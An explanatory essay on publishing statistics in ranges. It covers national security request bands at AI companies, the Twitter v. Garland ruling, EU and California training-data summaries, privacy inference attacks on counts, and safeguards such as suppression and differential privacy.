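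It is hard to know how many employers comply. State auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The law sets no pass mark, and employers don't have to act on the results, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes. The city could protect small groups by having employers publish only whether each impact ratio reached 0.8, the threshold in the federal "80 percent rule" for hiring. However, in the "culture fit" example, this would report both Asian women (0.33) and Asian men (0.78) as failures and hide how much worse the tool treated the women.

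## National security requests reported in bands

New York makes employers publish precise figures even for very small groups, but US federal law generally requires companies to use ranges if they publish how many secret national security requests they receive. Companies don't have to publish anything about these requests, but OpenAI and Anthropic both publish ranges.

The rules cover two kinds of request. The FBI can send a national security letter, which demands information such as subscriber details but not the content of messages. The government can also use orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which may cover content and usually need approval from a special court. Recipients generally have to keep both secret. Until 2014, even the total number that each company received was classified. The government relaxed this rule after Edward Snowden leaked surveillance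 documents and technology companies asked to disclose more about how much they cooperated. Congress wrote the new rules into law in 2015.

### The four permitted formats

Section 1874 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets companies choose among four formats for reporting national security requests. Each includes the number of requests and the number of targeted "customer selectors", which are identifiers such as email addresses.

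| Bucket width | Period | Detail allowed | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Six months | Letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders, with some breakdown by legal authority | 180 days for FISA orders |
| 500 | Six months | The same three categories, without the breakdown | 180 days for FISA orders |
| 250 | Six months | Everything combined | None |
| 100 | One year | Everything combined | One year |

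In the two most detailed formats, a company must also leave out the first FISA order for a new product or service until 540 days after receiving it. The government and a company can agree on a different format.

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2023) explains that the law generally allows narrower ranges if a company reveals less about the types of request. The company has to give a range for every category in its chosen format, even those in which it received no requests.

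In every format, the lowest band starts at zero. *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023), a federal appeals court ruling on these rules, gives the example of a company that received one FISA order for content, three for other data and no national security letters. In bands of 500, the company would report 0–499 for each of the three categories.

### What the companies' ranges reveal

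For July to December 2025, OpenAI reported 0–249 national security requests affecting 0–249 accounts. Anthropic uses the yearly format and reported 0–99 requests targeting 0–99 accounts for each of 2023 and 2024.

Anthropic (2026) updated its transparency page in July, but the page lists no newer report on government requests. Because of the one-year delay, the company can't publish its range for 2025 before the last day of 2026. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has newer figures for ordinary requests, covering January to June 2026, but no national security range.

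These ranges reveal almost nothing about a named person. If a service had 100 million accounts and at most 249 were affected, a randomly chosen account would have at most about a 1 in 400,000 chance of being among them. Someone who already suspected that Anna was under surveillance would learn nothing useful, since the range includes both zero and one affected account. The counting limit implies that readers learn almost nothing from an answer they could have predicted, and 0–249 is easy to predict if a company rarely receives such requests.

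The upper limit shows that national security requests affected fewer OpenAI accounts than ordinary requests did. In the same six months, OpenAI disclosed non-content data, such as names and payment details, from 307 accounts in response to ordinary requests. But the ranges hide any trend below the limit. Anthropic could have received no requests in 2023 and 99 in 2024, or the reverse.

A boundary attack would be very hard here because outsiders can't add national security requests to the count.

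### Combining ranges for the same period

An attacker could learn more if a company published both half-yearly and yearly ranges. Suppose a company reports 0–249 requests for each half of a year and then reports the yearly total in bands of 100. The yearly range limits what each half could have been.

| Yearly range | Possible requests in each half |
|---|---|
| Not published | 0–249 |
| 0–99 | 0–99 |
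| 100–199 | 0–199 |
| 200–299 | 0–249 |
| 300–399 | 51–249 |
| 400–499 | 151–249 |

If a company reports 0–249 requests for each half of a year, a yearly range of 0–99 caps both halves at 99 and cuts the possible pairs of half-yearly counts from 62,500 to 5,050. A yearly range of 300–399 would be more revealing, because it would prove that the company received requests in both halves. Even if one half had 249 requests, the other would need at least 51.

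The statute appears to prevent this, since a company is to use "one of" the four formats. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen different formats, but their ranges can't be combined in this way because they count requests to different companies. A leaked yearly total from OpenAI would work if it covered the same requests. An attacker would have to be more careful with the account figures, because the statute's formats count selectors, OpenAI counts accounts, and one account could have several selectors.

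### When a company sometimes writes "None"

A range that includes zero hides the existence of a request only if companies that received no requests also publish the range. The statute applies to recipients bound by a secrecy requirement, so it doesn't stop a company that has never received a request from saying so.

Automattic, which runs the publishing platform WordPress.com, reports on 31 six-month periods from 2010 to the first half of 2025. It writes "None" for 26 of them and gives ranges for the other five.

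| Period | Requests | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2010 | 2–249 | 2–249 |
| July–December 2012 | 2–249 | 9–249 |
| January–June 2013 | 1–249 | 5–249 |
| July–December 2016 | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| July–December 2019 | 1–249 | 1–249 |

Automattic's entry for late 2016 looks like OpenAI's, but readers can infer much more from it. Automattic evidently writes "None" when it can, so it almost certainly received at least one request in that period, and the range should be read as 1–249.

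The higher minimums probably reflect letters that Automattic is now free to acknowledge. In 2017 it said it had persuaded the government to lift the secrecy requirements on five earlier letters, and the minimums for 2010, 2012 and 2013 add up to five.

How much a reader can infer depends on how consistently the company writes "None". Suppose there is an even chance that a company received no requests in some period. If it always publishes 0–249, the range doesn't change those odds. If it writes "None" nine times out of ten when it has received no requests, and the range otherwise, seeing the range raises the probability of at least one request from 50 to 91 per cent.

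OpenAI's reports are harder to interpret because the one for July to December 2024 doesn't mention national security requests, while the one for late 2025 gives a range. OpenAI might have received its first request in between, or it might have changed what it reports. Leaving requests out of a report is much weaker evidence that there were none than reporting "None", because a company that has received secret requests can also choose to say nothing. Anthropic gave the same range for 2023 and 2024, so there is no change to interpret.

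Automattic's *Twitter Versus Lynch Amicus Brief February 2016* (2016) reports that WordPress.com hosted more than 70 million blogs. On a service that large, learning that the government asked about at least one account reveals little about any particular blogger. On a service with ten accounts, the same information would make each user a serious candidate for the target.

### Exact counts beside the ranges

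The ranges apply only to national security requests. In the same reports, OpenAI and Anthropic give exact counts of ordinary requests from police and other government agencies, however small the numbers are.

| Company and period | Type of request | Requests | Requests that led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | Emergency | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Emergency | 10 | 1 |
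| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | Non-content | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Content | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI answers an emergency request if it believes disclosing data is necessary to prevent a death or serious injury. In late 2024 it received one such request and disclosed data from one account. A stranger can't tell whose account it was. But suppose Anna's brother called the police because he feared for her life, and an officer told him they had sent OpenAI an emergency request. If OpenAI counted that request in this period, it must be the one in the table, so he can infer that OpenAI gave the police data from an account.

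He would learn much less from the figures for late 2025. Only one of the ten emergency requests led to a disclosure, so if he knew nothing else about the case, he would estimate a one in ten chance that his sister's request succeeded. However, the officer who made the successful request could infer that OpenAI disclosed nothing in response to the other nine.

Anyone who knows about a request can also learn its outcome from Anthropic's figures. The company disclosed nothing in response to the only non-content request it received in late 2024, and it provided data for both content requests in late 2025. But those two requests covered eight accounts, so someone who knew Anna's was among them couldn't be sure that Anthropic had disclosed her data.

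These are cases of group attribute disclosure. The risk is limited because the attacker must already know about the request, and the tables don't show which country or police force sent it. The risk also tends to fall as the number of requests grows. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, and a group of that size is less likely than a smaller one to all have the same outcome.

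Anthropic reported exactly zero content, non-content and emergency requests for January to June 2025. From this, a criminal suspect who used Claude could conclude that the police had not asked Anthropic for the suspect's data in those months, although the police could have asked an employer that provided the account. The ranges for national security requests are meant to prevent this kind of inference.

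### Why the bands include zero

The bands protect investigations rather than users. The government worries that people in the data will learn they are being watched, whereas in most privacy problems the attacker is an outsider who wants to learn about someone in the data. A foreign spy who saw an exact count of zero for a service would know it was safe to use, and might leave after seeing a sudden rise.

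Bress and VanDyke set out the government's reasons, which came mainly from Jay Tabb, then a senior FBI official. He said that more precise figures would show whether surveillance of a service was growing or shrinking, whether the government was collecting content, and whether it had used a particular kind of request at all. He also said that if one company published such figures, others would follow, and adversaries could compare services.

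The bands give users some protection as a side effect, since nobody can tell from a range of 0–249 whether the government has asked about Anna. But the law lets companies publish exact counts of ordinary requests, and those counts are more likely to expose her.

### Twitter's challenge

Twitter, now called X, argued that the bands were too wide. In April 2014 it asked the FBI to approve a report on the requests it received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including any zeros. It also proposed ranges of 1–99 for letters and FISA orders separately, and 1–24 for the two combined. The FBI refused but was willing to let Twitter say that the requests had affected an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its active users. Twitter sued that October, arguing that the restrictions violated its right to free speech.

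The change in where the ranges started mattered more than the change in their width. Twitter's 1–99 is only one number narrower than 0–99, but it would have confirmed that Twitter had received at least one request of that type. Twitter could then have written "zero" for any type it hadn't received, and adversaries would have learned which kinds of surveillance to worry about.

Automattic, a smaller company, says that bands of 250 may suit large companies with many requests but obscure how few a small company receives. It joined other companies in supporting Twitter's case.

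In 2017 the trial court found the government's explanation too general to justify the restrictions. The government later submitted more detailed classified evidence, and the court ruled in its favour in April 2020. The appeals court agreed in March 2023. It accepted that the restrictions were based on the content of speech, so the government had to show they were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Judge Bress, who wrote the main opinion, relied heavily on the classified evidence and concluded that the restrictions met this test. Judge VanDyke thought the public evidence was enough.

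Twitter also argued that the government should have to go to court promptly to justify such restrictions, as film censors have had to do since a 1965 Supreme Court decision. The appeals court rejected this argument because Twitter had learned the information only by taking part in a confidential government process. The EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Twitter, called the ruling "disappointing, dangerous". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 8, 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*.

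Outsiders will find it difficult to judge the decision because even Twitter's lawyer, who had passed a security check, could not see the classified evidence. The public argument for including zero is strong in principle, but companies that write "None" weaken it in practice, because an adversary who trusts them can already tell which services to prefer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Government’s Motion for Summary Judgment* lists Adobe, Cisco, Automattic, Wickr and Nest as companies that had reported receiving no requests in at least one period. Twitter had pointed the court to their reports, and the court accepted that the companies had made these statements without deciding whether they were true.

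## Training data described in size ranges

AI companies also describe the size of their training data in ranges, which are billions of times wider than the bands for national security requests. One range in the European Union's official form runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A range that wide reveals nothing about any individual, but the names of websites and datasets in the same disclosures can reveal more.

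### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the training data. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), where they tick one of three size ranges for each type of data.

| Type of data | Smallest range | Middle range | Largest range |
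|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

Companies may estimate these sizes and leave out datasets that keep changing. They don't have to reveal how much came from each source, but they do have to name:

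- any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type;
- the programs, called crawlers, that they used to collect web pages;
- the web domains that supplied the most content, meaning the top 10 per cent of all the domains they scraped;
- any AI models on the market that they used to generate training data.

A small company can list the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Companies that license data from copyright holders only have to say so and tick the types of data. In the section on users' data, companies have to give little more than a yes or no and a general description of the products that collected it.

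The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve things that developers must disclose. One is the number of data points, "which may be in general ranges", with estimates for datasets that keep changing. The law doesn't define the ranges, so developers can choose their own. They must also give the sources or owners of their datasets and state whether the data includes personal information, but they don't have to list domains.

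### Three summaries and a help page

The table compares three summaries from the summer of 2026: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its Apertus 1.5 models.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.5 | Apertus 1.5 |
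|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens ("17 trillion") |
| Images, audio and video | Largest range for all three | Largest range for all three | Middle range for images and audio, no video |
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | None | 18 |
| Web domains named | None | None | None |
| Users' data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT | Yes, including chats with Grok | No |

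OpenAI and xAI each list categories where the form calls for a list of domains. The two lists are nearly the same, and both end with "region-specific portals".

OpenAI's help page *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is even vaguer. It describes all the company's systems together, gives the size of their training data as "trillions of tokens" and states that some of the data "may include personal information". Readers can learn little from the last statement, since almost any large collection of web pages contains personal information.

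### Why the sizes reveal no one

Suppose Anna has published a million tokens online, or about 750,000 words. Her writing would make up one ten-millionth of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Removing it would change the published range only if the corpus exceeded 10 trillion tokens by less than a million. If the total were equally likely to fall anywhere between 9.5 and 10.5 trillion, the chance of that would be one in a million.

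Even at the edge of a range, an attacker would have to know the size of everything else in the corpus to within a million tokens. Anyone who knew that probably has access to the corpus and can search it for Anna. The attack would also work only if the company based its range on an exact count, and the rules allow an estimate. An estimate that is wrong by 1 per cent is out by 100 billion tokens, as much as 100,000 people like Anna would have written.

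A boundary attack with planted web pages would be impractical, because a company publishes only one answer for each model.

The counting limit leads to the same conclusion. Each of the four types of data is either absent or in one of three ranges, so the sizes in a summary together carry at most eight bits of information about trillions of tokens. They carry less if readers can guess that a leading company will tick the largest range every time.

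Much narrower ranges would be just as safe. If the Swiss institute rounded its 17 trillion tokens to the nearest trillion, the range would still be as large as the combined writing of a million people like Anna.

### Domains and owners

Many people use their own name as their web address, so a domain can identify a person even when a size can't. The Commission's form gives personal blogs as an example of sites a company might have scraped. If a company scraped 20 million domains, its list would contain the two million largest. A blog with hundreds of long posts could easily be among them, since many domains hold only a few pages. A small company that scraped more than 20,000 domains would list only the 1,000 largest, which are much less likely to include personal sites.

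If Anna's domain appeared on the list, readers would learn that the company had trained a model on something she published. This is membership inference, but the law is meant to disclose this information, because Anna needs it to object. The harm would usually be small, since her site is already public. If her domain were not on the list, readers would learn almost nothing, because the company might have scraped her site and found too little there to put it in the top tenth.

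The form requires only the last two parts of a web address, such as "example.com". This protects people who use a large blogging service, because the list would include the service's domain but not the names of individual blogs.

Comparing successive lists could reveal more than a single list. Companies that keep training a model must update its summary at least every six months if the new data changes the contents. If Anna's domain were on one list and missing from the next, she might have asked the company to stop using her site. But the domain might also have fallen below the cut-off, so the comparison would be weaker evidence than the difference attack on exact counts provides.

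These risks are still hypothetical, because companies have not published the lists. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. The Commission also recommends that companies tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain that isn't on the list. A company that does this should check that the person asking controls the domain, because otherwise anyone could ask about Anna's.

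California's requirement to name the "sources or owners" of datasets creates a different risk. The law covers fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law has no exemption for small companies. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a writing tool on letters from one therapist's practice and discloses the practice's name, a range of 10 to 20 letters, and the presence of personal information. Someone who knows that Anna was one of the therapist's few patients could reasonably suspect that the developer has a letter about her. The practice's name contributes more to that suspicion than the small range does.

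### Counting a phrase in an open corpus

The names of public datasets can reveal the most about individuals, because anyone can download these datasets and search them. Infini-gram, a tool that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, makes several open corpora easy to search. A user types a phrase, and the tool returns the exact number of times it occurs.

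The tool doesn't read the whole corpus for each question. Its makers prepare a sorted list in advance, called a suffix array, with one entry for every position in the text. The entries are in order of the text that starts at each position. For the six-word corpus "call anna today or call ben", sorted alphabetically, the list would be:

| Place in the list | Text from that position onwards |
|---|---|
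| 1 | anna today or call ben |
| 2 | ben |
| 3 | call anna today or call ben |
| 4 | call ben |
| 5 | or call ben |
| 6 | today or call ben |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another. "Call" starts the entries at places 3 and 4, so its count is 2. "Call anna" starts only the entry at place 3, so its count is 1. The tool finds the first and last matching entries with the same halving search that finds the edge of a range. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, finding each end takes about 40 steps, so a count takes about 80.

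Suppose someone enters "Anna Lind 555 0142" and gets a count of 1. They then know that this name comes directly before this number exactly once in the corpus. If they had guessed the number, the result would strongly confirm the guess, because a random seven-digit number has only a one in ten million chance of matching the one on the page. But they can't tell from the count whether the number is current, whether the page was accurate, or whether this is the Anna Lind they had in mind.

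A count of 0 is much weaker evidence, because the corpus might contain "555-0142" with a hyphen or put Anna's job title between her name and her number. A count of 2 might mean that two sources agree or that the corpus contains two copies of one page.

Someone who doesn't know the number may be able to find it. If the tool treats each digit as a separate token, they can work out a seven-digit number one digit at a time in at most 70 searches. This works like the attack on Facebook, but needs no padding. If the tool also displays the text around a match, they could find the page itself even faster.

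Withholding counts below 10 wouldn't help if the tool could also count occurrences of either of two phrases. The attacker could pick an unrelated phrase that occurs 100 times and ask how often either that phrase or Anna's name with her number occurs. An answer of 101 would reveal that her name and number appear together once. Limits on the tool also wouldn't stop someone who downloaded the corpus. The publisher has to remove Anna's number from the text to protect her.

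The Swiss institute runs filters to remove personal information from its text datasets. With exact counts, Anna can check whether a filter missed her number, but she has to search the right version. The institute filtered the public datasets again before training, so a count of 1 in the original doesn't prove that Apertus trained on her number. The institute plans to publish the filtered versions too.

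The institute also used a training method meant to stop the model from memorizing passages longer than 50 tokens word for word. A name and telephone number are much shorter than that, so this method does not replace removing them from the training data.

A count is less informative for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its many versions it used or which pages it kept after filtering. Finding Anna's number in the archive would show only that OpenAI might have trained on it.

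### Too coarse for whom?

Copyright holders and researchers complain instead that these disclosures reveal too little. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future objects that the Commission accepts broad ranges instead of precise figures, and doubts that the summaries can show people whether a company used their data. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a small open model with 3 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 3 Pro now both fall in the largest text range.

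*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method the AI Accountability Lab uses to grade each summary on transparency and usefulness. By early December 2026, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus 1.5's got a B+ and an A+. In August the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of those companies had not published a summary.

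More detail might not be enough to hold a company to account. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that people also need to know the practices and reasoning behind a dataset, which a list of contents leaves out.

The Commission chose broad ranges to protect trade secrets about how companies select and combine their data, not to protect people's privacy. Open Future replies that the large developers all train on much the same public material, so full disclosure would reveal no secrets. That is plausible for web pages but less so for private datasets and for the proportions in which a company mixes its sources. Companies can't defend the three size ranges on privacy grounds, because an exact total wouldn't expose anyone either. Privacy is a better argument for caution about domain lists, though the people whose domains are listed are often the ones who most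 want to see them.

xAI has taken the trade-secret argument to court. Twitter had sued for permission to publish more than the government allowed, whereas xAI wants to publish less than California requires. When it sued in December 2025, it argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It claims that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

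In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). California likewise argues on appeal that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

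MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief supporting the law, in which researchers warn that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information. This is true, but a developer can satisfy AB 2013's requirement on personal information with a yes or no, which doesn't tell Anna whether the information is hers.

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so xAI's constitutional claims remain undecided. Developers must publish their summaries in the meantime.

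## Safeguards for releasing statistics in ranges

A range of 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens does not expose anyone, but counts of people or their conversations often need more protection than rounding. A publisher can use wide bands, withhold small groups, restrict what outsiders can do, or add noise to the counts. Of these, only noise sets a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn, and the publisher can still release the noisy counts as ranges.

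### Bands and blanks

Wider bands work well against readers who can't influence the count, but they barely slow an attacker who can add records and ask again.

Band edges should stay the same in every release, because readers can combine partly overlapping bands to narrow down a value. A publisher who wants two levels of detail can divide each band of 50 into five bands of 10, so that a reader who has the narrower band learns nothing more from the wider one.

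Totals need similar care. Suppose a company reports that 40–49 people in sales, 110–119 in engineering, 20–29 in finance and 0–9 in legal discussed a medical topic with its chatbot. If it also reports a total of 190–199, readers can rule out any combination of department counts that adds up to less than 190 or more than 199. The company could instead add up the lower ends of the four ranges, then the upper ends, and report a total of 170–206. This reveals nothing new, because readers could already calculate it from the published ranges.

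A minimum group size should count people, not conversations, because one heavy user can supply 50 conversations. It should also apply to the people left out of a published subgroup. If a company publishes figures for 100 users and for 97 of them, readers can subtract to learn about the other three. The company also needs a rule against publishing unanimous results, since these reveal everyone's answer even in a group of 200.

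To stop readers from recovering a withheld count by subtraction, a publisher can use complementary suppression, which means withholding further counts as well. Suppose a company withholds counts below 10 and has these exact figures:

| Team | Full-time | Part-time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 42 | 38 | 80 |
| Finance | 28 | 31 | 59 |
| Legal | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 76 | 81 | 157 |

If the company withholds only the 6, readers can recover it, because 18 − 12 = 6. If it also withholds the 12, they can use the first column, since 76 − 42 − 28 = 6. The company therefore has to withhold the 28 as well, and also the 31, because readers could otherwise calculate the 28 as 59 − 31. With all four counts withheld, readers can tell only that the number of full-time legal staff is between 0 and 18, provided that the company doesn't mark which of the four was the small count.

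The company has now withheld three harmless counts to protect one, and side information can still narrow down the protected count. If a reader knows that finance has only 30 full-time chatbot users, at least 4 of the 34 people missing from the first column must be in legal.

### Restricting and testing attacks

Limits on the number of questions have to be very strict and apply to all accounts combined, because about ten answers are enough to find the edge of even a wide range. To limit planted records, a company can exclude new accounts and count only a few conversations from each user. This makes an attack harder, but if the company releases statistics only when they cover at least five accounts, an attacker still needs only four old ones.

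A fresh random sample for each report hinders comparisons between reports, but not within one.

Delaying releases slows attacks that depend on feedback. If a company reports twice a year, an attacker needs five years to get ten answers, and the true count will probably have changed by then. But if a statistic reveals Anna's illness, publishing it six months later may be just as harmful.

Outside testers can find weaknesses that the publisher missed, as the Imperial College team did when it traced one of Anthropic's clusters to a software project. But if testers fail to expose any of 100 randomly chosen users, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 30,000 people among a million users. Testers also need the resources of a real attacker, such as test accounts, what a colleague would know about the target, and any tables that have leaked.

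### Noise first, range second

The standard way to make a count differentially private is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. The publisher first works out the count's sensitivity, written Δ, which is the most that one person could change it. Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, define this as the largest change possible in any dataset, not just the actual one. The noise *x* then has the density

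$$f(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta}\, e^{-\varepsilon |x| / \Delta}.$$

The noise has a scale of Δ/ε, which determines its spread. One person's data shifts the centre of the noisy result's probability curve by at most Δ. This changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the limit set by the definition of differential privacy.

Suppose each person adds at most 1 to the count and the publisher chooses ε = 0.5, so the noise scale is 2. The publisher adds the noise and then reports only whether the result is below or above 49.5. A true count of 49 lands in the upper range if the noise is more than 0.5, which happens with probability ½ × e^(−0.5/2), or 39 per cent. A true count of 50 lands there unless the noise is less than −0.5, so it has a 61 per cent chance of being reported in the upper range.

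| True count | Reported in the upper range, plain rounding | Reported in the upper range, noise first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Never | 0.4% |
| 49 | Never | 39% |
| 50 | Always | 61% |
| 60 | Always | 99.7% |

With plain rounding, an attacker who had brought the count to the edge of a range would learn for certain whether Anna was in the group. Adding noise would reduce the attacker's chance of guessing correctly to 61 per cent, assuming they started at even odds.

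Converting a noisy count to a range can't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the conversion uses only the noisy count and anyone could do it. The same applies to replacing a negative count with zero. Researchers call this property immunity to post-processing.

The differential privacy guarantee no longer covers the whole release if the publisher looks at the true data again, for example to drop groups with fewer than 15 real members. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* notes that Facebook's pandemic maps of people's movements left out regions with fewer than 300 users, apparently without using differential privacy for that step. Urania avoids this problem by comparing each cluster's noisy size with the minimum cluster size.

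The order also affects how much noise the publisher needs. If the publisher rounded the count to the nearest 10 before adding noise, one person could change the rounded count by 10, so the same protection would require noise with a scale of 20 instead of 2.

A noisy range may not contain the true count. With noise of scale 2 and bands of 10, a true count of 45 is reported in the 40–49 band about 92 per cent of the time, but a true count of 49 only about 61 per cent of the time.

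### Twenty answers and thirty conversations

Each new answer about the same people weakens the guarantee. If a publisher repeats the calculation 20 times with new noise, the values of ε add up to 20 × 0.5 = 10. One person's data could then make a set of answers up to 22,000 times as likely, compared with 1.6 times for a single answer. An attacker who guesses whether the count is 49 or 50 by following the majority of the 20 answers, and tossing a coin if they tie, will be correct about 84 per cent of the time.

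To keep the total at 0.5, the publisher would have to use ε = 0.025 for each answer, which means a scale of 40. Half of the noisy counts would then be off by more than 28. It is much better to draw the noise once, store the noisy count and use it every time. (Adding up the values of ε is always safe, but more careful methods can sometimes prove a lower total.)

The ε values of different statistics also add up if one person can affect all of them, but not if each statistic counts a separate group of people. If everyone belongs to only one team, a company can publish a noisy count for each team at ε = 0.5, and the total is still 0.5.

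Protecting heavy users takes more noise. Suppose a company counts conversations, and one user has 30 about the same topic. Removing that user lowers the count by 30, so noise of scale 2 protects a single conversation at ε = 0.5 but protects all 30 only at ε = 15. To protect the whole user at ε = 0.5, the noise needs a scale of 30/0.5 = 60, and half of the counts will then be off by more than 41.

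Counting people solves this for a single topic, but a user with 30 conversations on 30 different topics still adds 1 to each of 30 counts. The company can also cap contributions by counting at most three conversations from each user across all topics. A scale of 6 is then enough, though the figures will understate heavy use.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that chooses such caps automatically. The system aims to set each cap at the 83rd percentile of what people contribute, which it estimates with differential privacy from a separate part of the data.

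They also show why setting the cap at an exact percentile would be unsafe. Suppose Anna's data counts towards the group "normal" and perhaps also towards "embarrassing". An attacker mixes her data with 82 planted records that belong to one group and 17 that belong to both. When the 100 records are sorted by how many groups they belong to, Anna's is the 83rd. A cap set at the 83rd percentile is therefore 2 if she belongs to "embarrassing" and 1 if she doesn't. Even if the company doesn't publish the cap, the attacker can work it out from the amount of noise.

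### Adding noise only near the edge

Protivash and colleagues attacked a relaxed form of differential privacy that sets the noise according to how much one person could change the answer in the actual dataset, instead of in any possible dataset. When counts are released in bands, this method adds noise only to counts near the edge of a band. A publisher might think that is enough, because the band already hides the other counts.

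The attacker asks whether a count is above a threshold, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Suppose the threshold is 49. If the true count is 30, no single person can change the answer, so the system adds no noise and returns exactly 0. If the count is 49 or 50, one person could change the answer, so the system adds noise and might return 3.7. Any answer other than 0 or 1 therefore shows that the count is 49 or 50. If the answer for a threshold of 48 is also noisy, the count must be 49.

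The noise reveals more than a truthful yes or no would. Protivash and colleagues used such questions to reconstruct whole datasets, however small the claimed ε was. They showed that the attack also works if the system always adds noise but adds more near the threshold.

### What companies have deployed

In October 2025, Lagzdin and Ramage announced in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that Google was using differential privacy to study Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. If a user has opted in, their phone encrypts some transcripts and sends them to Google. A language model sorts the transcripts into topics inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides data even from the machine's operator. The system then adds noise to the number of transcripts on each topic.

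Google's published chart of these topics uses ε = 1 for each user. Because Google adds the noise to the final counts, this privacy guarantee holds even if a developer asks the model a question designed to single out one person. Outsiders can inspect the code and check that Google is running it, but the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through clues such as how long a calculation takes.

However, Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. To protect a user for a week, engineers must schedule uploads so that each phone sends only one that week. Google plans to group uploads by user instead. It also plans to add a minimum group size, but only where everyone trusts the system's operator, since fake records can make a group look larger.

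Apple adds noise earlier, on each person's device. To find popular requests for Genmoji, its AI-generated emojis, Apple polls devices on whether a particular phrase has appeared on them, and some devices send random replies. Apple says it can't discover a term until hundreds of people have used it. Apple's description doesn't give a value of ε, so outsiders can't tell how strong the privacy guarantee is.

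Adding noise on each device lets users avoid trusting Apple with their true answers, but it makes the totals less accurate. Suppose each of 10,000 devices sends the true answer half the time and otherwise sends yes or no by coin toss, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. Apple's estimate of how many people used a rare phrase would typically be off by about 87, compared with about 1 if a company collected the true answers and added noise only to the total at the same ε.

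Most of the figures below come from Ted's list.

| Release | ε | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, image requests to Gemini | At most 0.04 | One conversation |
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | One user |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | One user for one day |
| Google, Recorder topics | 1 | One user |
| Google, pandemic mobility reports | 2.64 | One user for one day |
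| Apple, popular emojis | 4 | One user for one day |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics | 34.9 | One user, for one month and one analyst |

These values aren't directly comparable because the guarantees cover different things. Someone who appeared in Google's mobility reports for 30 days would have a total ε of up to 79. Wikimedia's guarantee for earlier years covered only 30 page views a day, or 300 before February 2017, so people who viewed more pages had less protection.

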